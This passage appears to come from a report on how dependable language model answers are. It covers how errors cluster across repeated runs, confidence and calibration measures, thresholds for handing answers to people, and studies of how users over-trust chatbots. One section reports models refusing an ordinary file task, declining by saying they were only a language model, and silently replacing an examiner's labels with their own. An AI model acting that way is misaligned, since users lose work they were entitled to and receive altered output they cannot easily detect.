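GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, shows how strongly the errors were concentrated. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, so about 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong. Independent errors at that rate would leave 70% of families with a perfect 16, but Astra scored 92.4%. If the score averages over every choice of four answers from the six, as in the standard formula, a single error removes at least two thirds of a family's credit. Astra lost the equivalent of full credit for about ten families, so all of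 its errors would then have fallen in at most 15 of the 136 families, and at least a fifth of its answers in those families would have been wrong.

Clustering also appears in professional tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The last column below shows how often all eight runs would succeed if every task had the same chance of failure.

| Model | One run | All eight runs | All eight, if independent |
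|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | Under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | Under 0.01% |

Opus 5.5 succeeded on all eight runs for 44% of tasks, on only some runs for 43%, and on none for 13%. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same success rate on a single run, but Gemini completed almost a fifth of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi completed none of them every time. An auditor who knew which tasks Gemini always completed might leave those to Gemini, but she would have no such tasks to leave to Kimi.

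*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains the pattern with a hidden condition that several runs share, such as the task's difficulty or the prompt template. Compared with independent runs at the same average success rate, *k* runs that share a condition are more likely to all succeed and also more likely to all fail. Retrying therefore helps less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

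### What clustering means for a user

Asking a chatbot the same question again takes little effort, but how many errors this catches depends on whether they cluster on particular questions. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. If every question has the same 10% chance of a wrong answer each time, then when the first answer is wrong, the second will be right 90% of the time and so disagree with it. In the taxpayer's decision rule, *d* is then at least 0.9. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten every time, *d* is zero, and the second answer makes her more confident in the error.

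Real models fall somewhere in between. The results for Opus 5.5 on one and two runs imply that after a failed run, the next run on the same task failed about 70% of the time, compared with 31% overall. The two failed runs may contain different mistakes, so a user who compared the results might still notice a difference. But a user who reruns a failed task and accepts the new result will usually get another failure.

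Knowing where a model is weak is more useful when its errors cluster. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception. According to Faisal, mistakes about positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Someone who uses a chatbot to read diagrams and rewrite text would therefore do well to check its diagram readings first. The 73% also depends on how many of the exam's questions involve images, so it isn't an error rate for images.

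Users would need to redraw such a map when the model changes, and a map by broad subject may be too coarse. A chatbot may have a good average score on state tax questions and still give a wrong answer to everyone who asks about one state's filing rule. Repeated runs of the same question can show an evaluator that the failure is persistent, but only if she tests a question about that rule.

### Runs that fail outright

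Some failures vary from run to run, and these are often easier to see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a 60-question endocrinology exam and asked them to fill in a table with eight details about each question, such as its type, its difficulty and the knowledge it tested. They ran the ordinary web version of each model three times, in separate sessions. A question counted as a success only if all eight details were right.

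Three models made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed at least one run entirely. GLM-5.1 once refused to read the file, Kimi K2.6 once reached a tool-use limit, and Gemini 3.5 Flash twice declined, saying it was only a language model. With failed runs counted as zero, their success rates were 67%, 67% and 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got everything right in all three runs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single run would have ranked the three unreliable models among the best, but that depends on the run. One of GLM-5.1's three runs failed, so picking one of them at random would have had a one-in-three chance of showing the failure. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often a model fails. One failure in three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

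When a table is missing, the user loses time but can see the problem and try again or do the work herself. Retrying would not have helped with Qwen 3.7, which returned only five of the 60 questions on every run. ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 was also consistently poor. It completed all three runs but got only 25.6% of the questions entirely right, mainly because it shortened the descriptions of the knowledge each question tested. On one question, four models replaced the examiner's label for the level of knowledge required with a label of their own. A user could have found this change only by comparing their tables with the original exam.

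## Predicting which individual answers are wrong

If each answer came with a score for how likely it was to be right, the taxpayer could save effort by checking only those with low scores. Researchers have several ways of producing such a score. Most do better than chance, but they also give high scores to many wrong answers.

### Where the scores come from

The probabilities that a model computes as it writes can serve as a score. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces, or *tokens*, in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. Long answers look improbable by this measure, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A more serious problem is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. A model may put nearly all its probability on one deadline but split it between "April 15", "It's April 15" and "the fifteenth of April", so each version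 looks doubtful.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a number. The reply can be a poor guide even to how consistently the model answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of whether their hedging matches how often their repeated answers contradict each other, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. A variant called P(True) shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether the main one is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as its confidence score.

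Agreement between repeated answers can also serve as a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in most of their tests).
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides.
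3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The measure in the last step is *semantic entropy*. In its simplest form it is

−Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group *c*. If all ten answers give April 15, the entropy is 0. If seven give April 15, two April 18 and one June 15, it is 0.80. If all ten differ, it is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. The full version also uses token probabilities, but the simple count works about as well and needs no access to the model's internals.

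Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary in meaning, so in the second case it is 0.80 whether the taxpayer's reply said April 15 or June 15. She would learn more from the share of samples that agree with her reply, which is 70% for April 15 and 10% for June 15. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of a British television service, some answers gave the year and others the full date. The method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

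An evaluator can also train a separate predictor on questions the model has already answered, along with a judge's grades for those answers. The predictor learns which features are associated with wrong answers, such as the question's topic or patterns in the model's internal calculations. It can learn to recognise errors that the model makes every time, but only if the training questions resemble the new ones.

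### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

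Σ (n_b/N) |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, a_b is the share of them in group *b* that are right and c_b is their average confidence. The model was right 80% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.9 and 40% of the time when it was 0.6. Its calibration error is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the acceptance threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs and the same score in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A perfect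 signal would have an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5.

Two other ways of scoring the same ten answers show how much the measures can differ. The last column is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

| Confidence signal | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
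| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.98 for wrong ones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.384 |

The constant 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which four answers are wrong. A user who knew the right threshold could find every error with the last signal, even though it is very poorly calibrated.

The Brier score reflects both a signal's calibration and how well it separates easier answers from harder ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard way of splitting the score into three parts. For the first signal, the score is 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04. A constant, calibrated signal would score 0.24. The 0.025 is a penalty for poor calibration, and the 0.04 is a credit for separation.

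Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. An evaluator with enough graded answers could relabel scores of 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.4, which would remove the first signal's calibration error. The AUROC would stay at 0.71, because relabelling doesn't change how the answers are ranked. Improving discrimination requires new information about the answers.

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for token probabilities, P(True) and a predictor trained on the model's internal state. They tested small and medium-sized models from 2023, which answered from memory. Yona and colleagues reviewed later work as well and found that AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

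### Reading a handover threshold from a table

Someone has to choose the score below which a person takes over. Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 tax answers, 100 of which are wrong, and sorts all 1,000 by score. The last two columns show the result if the user accepts every answer in a given row and the rows above it.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Error rate in this row | Share accepted so far | Error rate among accepted |
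|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 14 | 7% | 70% | 2.7% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 150 | 21 | 14% | 85% | 4.7% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 95% | 7.4% |
| Below 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 100% | 10.0% |

A company that wants at most 5% errors among accepted answers would set the threshold at 0.80. It would accept 85% of the 1,000 answers and hand over the other 150, which contain 60 of the 100 errors. If the score were useless, the last column would be 10% in every row, and handing over 150 answers would catch only about 15 errors.

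The average in the last column can hide groups of answers that are too error-prone to accept unchecked, though. One in seven answers scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 is wrong, and the company meets its target only because the higher-scoring answers are so accurate. The taxpayer's cost rule applies to each answer separately and has her check any answer that is less than 95.3% likely to be right. She should therefore look at the error rate in each row and check the answers that score below 0.95.

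The threshold is also only as reliable as the sample used to set it. If 5 of 500 answers are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence. The signal in this example is invented, and it is a good one, with an AUROC of about 0.86.

### The cost of removing most errors

Yona and colleagues simulated a more typical signal. Their hypothetical model gets 25% of questions wrong, and its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.71. To cut errors to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence is low, the model has to discard 52% of its valid answers, a loss they call a "utility tax". This loss would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which is higher than any value they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

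The 5% in this example is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong. To get errors down to 5% of the answers given, the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers, according to the score distributions Yona and colleagues used. Some wrong answers in the simulation have very high scores, so they pass even a strict threshold.

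If the user can check the doubtful answers, she doesn't lose the 39 right answers that fall below the threshold, but she has to check them along with 20 wrong ones. Checking 59 answers to find 20 errors is still more efficient than checking all 100 to find 25.

Yona and colleagues propose that models still give the doubtful answers but hedge them. They argue that a model can't always detect that it is wrong, but can detect that it would answer differently if asked again, and should convey this. Their argument concerns short factual questions that models answer from memory, often about obscure people or places. A model that can search the web may avoid many of these errors, but it still needs some signal for when to search. They acknowledge the objection that the information may already exist inside the model and that researchers just need better ways to extract it.

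### Scoring the question instead of the answer

A predictor can also work from the question alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2024 study of difficulty, took this approach in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They replaced the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through. Each scale has a *rubric*, a written guide with examples for every level from 0 to 5 or more.

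A question about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved without her knowing might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a question at level 4, and one in 100 at level 3. The researchers did not measure those proportions.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and built an ability profile for each model. For every scale, they took the questions that rated no higher on any other scale, plotted the model's success rate against the level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A small DeepSeek model, for example, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a set of school word problems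 that typically rate 2 and 1 on those scales, but 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that rate around 4 or 5.

The main predictor is a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees. The researchers trained one for each model on that model's graded answers. It takes the 18 ratings, plus a nineteenth for how easily someone could guess the answer, and estimates the probability that the model will succeed. It doesn't use the model's profile, which explains the model's results. Because the predictor needs only the question, a company could use it to send a question to a person before the model answers.

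The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares this predictor with two others that use the wording of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models. "Familiar tasks" means new questions from tasks used to train the predictor.

| Input to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
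|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text, read by a retrained LLaMA model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged word meanings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings predict errors no better than the retrained LLaMA model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on new ones. Their calibration error was small, rising from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks. Discrimination dropped unevenly across models, with an AUROC on new benchmarks of still 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest reasoning model in the study. The researchers put this down partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

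*ADeLe*, a project summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The predictor would probably be less useful than these figures suggest to someone with a narrow set of questions. The test questions ranged from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and much of the predictor's success comes from telling such different questions apart. Questions about the filing deadlines of two states might get identical ratings, and therefore identical scores, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong.

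To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people applied the rubrics to 900 questions, 50 for each scale. Three people rated each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took a majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86, and was 0.75 on its worst scale, on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. The five people's agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. But all five helped write the paper, so the check shows only that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as the research team does. Outsiders might apply them differently, and some of the questions were beyond the raters' expertise.

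In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) later used 16 of the scales to pick small, varied samples of benchmark questions. With 0.25% of the questions in a popular collection of benchmarks, they predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This reduces the amount of testing needed, but a user can't tell from a predicted overall score which answers to check.

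### Confident and consistent errors

If a model learned last year's deadline and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a right answer repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and state that it doesn't help with systematic ones. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 84 of 100 questions, and four of those answers are wrong. A user who accepts only unanimous answers will still have an error rate of 4.8% and can't set a stricter threshold to reduce it.

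Errors can also become harder to detect as a long answer goes on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined false claims in long answers by four small Qwen3 models. False claims that came straight after another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than those that started a run of errors. They were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti attributes this to the model continuing from what it has already written. If an answer begins by assigning the taxpayer to the wrong state, the deadline and forms that follow may be consistent with that mistake, and the model's uncertainty drops back to normal within a few words.

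Asking about each claim separately should help with this. To check long biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into single claims and write questions that each one would answer. They then compared new answers to those questions with the original claim. A taxpayer could do something similar by asking in a new conversation which state should get her return, although this won't expose a mistake the model repeats.

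The same weakness appears in tasks with many steps. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can leave a system highly confident in a wrong result. The paper proposes a predictor trained on the whole record of a run, including how confidence changed along the way. On an unfamiliar benchmark, a version trained on varied tasks had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared. Low calibration error alone doesn't show that the predictor can distinguish failed runs from successful ones, as the constant signal of 0.6 illustrates.

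### What newer models have changed

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out tasks with tools, and rated their own confidence when they finished. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on 26 customer-service tasks, but not on 165 tasks involving web research and working with files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

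Better calibration can come from better accuracy alone. A model that reports 95% confidence every time has a calibration error of 0.35 if it is right 60% of the time, and only 0.05 if it is right 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues don't test whether this explains their results, but the possibility is a reason to check discrimination before relying on a newer model's confidence.

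Faulty answer keys can also distort measurements of calibration. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the customer-service benchmark's original 50 tasks. On the full set, the agents looked less well calibrated, partly because the key marked some confident, correct work as wrong.

The training that turns a raw model into a chatbot may also weaken the confidence signal. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that raw models are often well calibrated and become overconfident during this training. They also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, even though extended reasoning often led to more factual errors. A user who switches to a reasoning model may therefore get a more useful confidence score but also more errors, and may need a new threshold.

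## Where people expect the model to succeed

Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot gets 1% of federal tax questions wrong and 15% of state ones. A taxpayer could use those figures to decide which answers to check, but she hasn't seen them. She has asked three federal questions, found the answers were right, and concluded that the chatbot is good at tax. When it tells her which state to file her return in, she accepts the answer without checking it.

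*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can tell where it is reliable. Researchers can identify those areas, but users who don't know the findings have to guess from the answers they happen to have seen.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict where a language model will succeed. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law exams to logic puzzles. Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalization function* for how a person's expectation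 of success on one question depends on the answer they have seen to another.

Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. They used the replies so far to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted fairly well whether estimates would change, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right.

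According to BERT's predictions, people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Their inferences seem sensible but can be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made participants more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording.

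### Why a stronger model can be riskier

In principle, a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still leave its users worse off. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. People soon learn to give the limited model only arithmetic, and they get 100 right answers. When they see the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, they give it all 300 questions and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. They are worse off with the stronger model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

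To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will succeed, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α is how many times as bad it is to trust a wrong answer as to miss a right one. Someone who weighs the two errors this way should use the model when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect score is 1.

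| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, stronger models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because a few good answers make people too confident in them.

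The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions the model gets *wrong*, and it improves little when a model gets fewer wrong. Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and people are 63% confident about each question, while another gets 65 wrong and people are 61% confident. Their scores would be 0.380 and 0.391, close to those of GPT-4 and Alpaca. But if people used each model in proportion to their confidence, they would accept about 13 wrong answers from the stronger model and 40 from the weaker one.

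The differences are also small and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. BERT supplied the confidence values, and nobody chose which questions to give a model. The scores suggest that, for each of the eight models, people would be a little over 60% confident about the questions it got wrong. The stronger models made fewer errors, but people were no better at predicting those errors.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

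A user also gets clues from the answer itself, such as how sure it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much these clues reveal by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how well the two match the model's actual accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

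In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

In the second experiment, 179 people did the same, but the researchers varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Participants were less confident when the wording was less sure. Longer explanations made them more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a reliable difference.

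Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. To do this, they used only the responses from the second experiment in which the participant had happened to see the matching wording.

| Model | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording | AUROC: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
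|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between about a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, matched wording still had an average AUROC of 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

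The choice of questions probably exaggerates people's overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the trivia questions right, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on this selection. This matters less for the discrimination result, because someone who misjudged the model's overall accuracy could still have rated its right answers higher than its wrong ones.

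Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, and matched wording didn't make those more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The taxpayer is better placed because she can look up a date she doubts.

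Matching a model's wording to its confidence also works only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models' stated confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones are not always better calibrated.

### The same phrase in different subjects

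People also interpret a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" differently depending on the subject. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this with a trivia game in *REL-A.I*. Players saw a question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the reply or say they would look up the answer later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up.

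Fifty people played with questions from five subjects. The table shows how often they relied on each type of phrase.

| Phrase | Mathematics | Algebra | Philosophy | Religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm certain it's...") | 90% | 87% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Moderate ("I believe it's...") | 59% | 60% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Uncertain ("It could be...") | 15% | 12% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

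When a reply used a moderate or uncertain phrase, players relied on it noticeably more often if the subject was mathematics or algebra. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest that people expected chatbots to calculate well because older machines did, although the chatbots of the time only predicted text. The phrases came from models from 2023 and earlier. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so this expectation may now be more accurate, but players had no evidence for it in the game.

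The study also reports that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. This figure is a correlation across players and doesn't measure the effect of making a model seem more competent. In the experiment, one of two otherwise identical chatbots began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Players who thought the greeting made the chatbot much more competent also relied on it much more, but on average the greetings increased reliance by only 1.7%.

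Players also relied on moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure", about five percentage points more often when the chatbot's other replies sounded uncertain than when they sounded certain. They could therefore rely on one chatbot's "I'm pretty sure" more than another's, even if both chatbots were equally accurate when they used the phrase.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the game with bilingual players, who relied on confident phrases 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test, 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 7.5% of confident English answers and 11.7% of Japanese ones would be wrong but used anyway. The estimate is rough because the reliance rates came from geography trivia and the error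 rates from exam questions. It also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That was bound to be true in the game, because players couldn't see the answers, but it may not be true elsewhere.

### Judging a model like a person

If a person fails an easy sum, it is reasonable to doubt that she can do calculus. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people reason about models the same way. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, compared with 67% for people. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether the model would solve it.

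The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions of the model's results. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when other participants predicted a person's results. They also lost more confidence when the model failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Reasoning this way would have been less misleading for the models in the 2024 study of difficulty, because those models did become less accurate as questions got harder for people.

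*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

Judging a model like a person can also make people rely on it too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents failed answers from a real parenting chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have made. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting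 articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes put people off a generally good source.

### Whether stakes and practice help

Participants in many of these studies had little reason to be careful. Vafa and colleagues paid a fixed fee, as did Steyvers and colleagues, and the players in the trivia game knew that their points would not affect their pay. Participants also had little time to get to know the model. A taxpayer who faces a $200 penalty and uses the same chatbot every week might judge it more accurately.

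In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effects of money and practice. In it, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI system. After each decision, they learned whether their choice had succeeded and received a small bonus if it had. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

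After 60 rounds, 55% of participants chose the best policy when the AI had a name and a human-like style, and 34% gave it both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it both kinds. Some of these mistakes could be bad luck, because someone who tried the AI and people 15 times each on easy problems would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time. But luck doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups, since both faced the same odds. Small bonuses and 60 rounds of practice evidently didn't remove the misjudgement, though larger stakes might have more effect.

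Practice may not help at all if users never learn which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students discuss five questions with GPT-4.5, a model from 2025. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of a student's first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student was very sure of.

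Among students who were told the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the model in the fifth conversation if it had been right in the earlier ones, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which are not significantly different. In an earlier version without feedback, students rated a model that was always wrong as less accurate than one that was always right, but followed its advice just as often in the last conversation. Students generally relied on the model heavily at first, and relied on it less only when they had evidence of errors.

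The experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers told the model to persuade people and a chatbot is rarely wrong every time. The experiment also varied the model's overall accuracy rather than its accuracy by subject. Students who got feedback on a helpful model learned, correctly, that it had been reliable, but two thirds of them then abandoned a right answer after the model argued against it. Users need to learn which subjects the model gets wrong, as well as how often it is wrong overall.

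Evidence from less controlled settings is more limited. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users of AI agents learned what the agents could do by trial and error, and their understanding remained incomplete and specific to the task. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which surveyed users only once, calls for studies of how trust changes with repeated use and software updates.

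In everyday use, people also find out about only some of a model's errors. Suppose the taxpayer asks 100 questions and accepts the answers. Ten are wrong, but she discovers only two of the errors. Her experience suggests that the chatbot is right 98% of the time, which is high enough for her to stop checking under her decision rule, but the true figure of 90% is too low.

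## Whether people catch wrong answers

A taxpayer whose chatbot makes ten errors may find out about only two, and only by luck, perhaps when a penalty notice arrives. So to measure how many errors people catch when they decide whether to use an answer, researchers need answers they already know are wrong. They also have to record what people do with right answers, because someone who rejects every answer will catch every error.

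### Ways to observe reliance

In many experiments, like the one by Bo and colleagues, participants answer both before and after they see the model's advice, so researchers can tell whether it changed their minds. The results apply less well to people who go straight to the chatbot, because answering first makes participants think about the question. Researchers also label the same behavior differently. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a participant who switches from a wrong answer to the model's correct one shows "appropriate reliance" in one scoring scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

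Other experiments put a chatbot next to the question and let participants decide whether to open it. This is closer to everyday use, but people may open the chatbot mainly when they are stuck, so comparing those who opened it with those who didn't can be misleading. It is fairer to compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with a randomly chosen group that wasn't.

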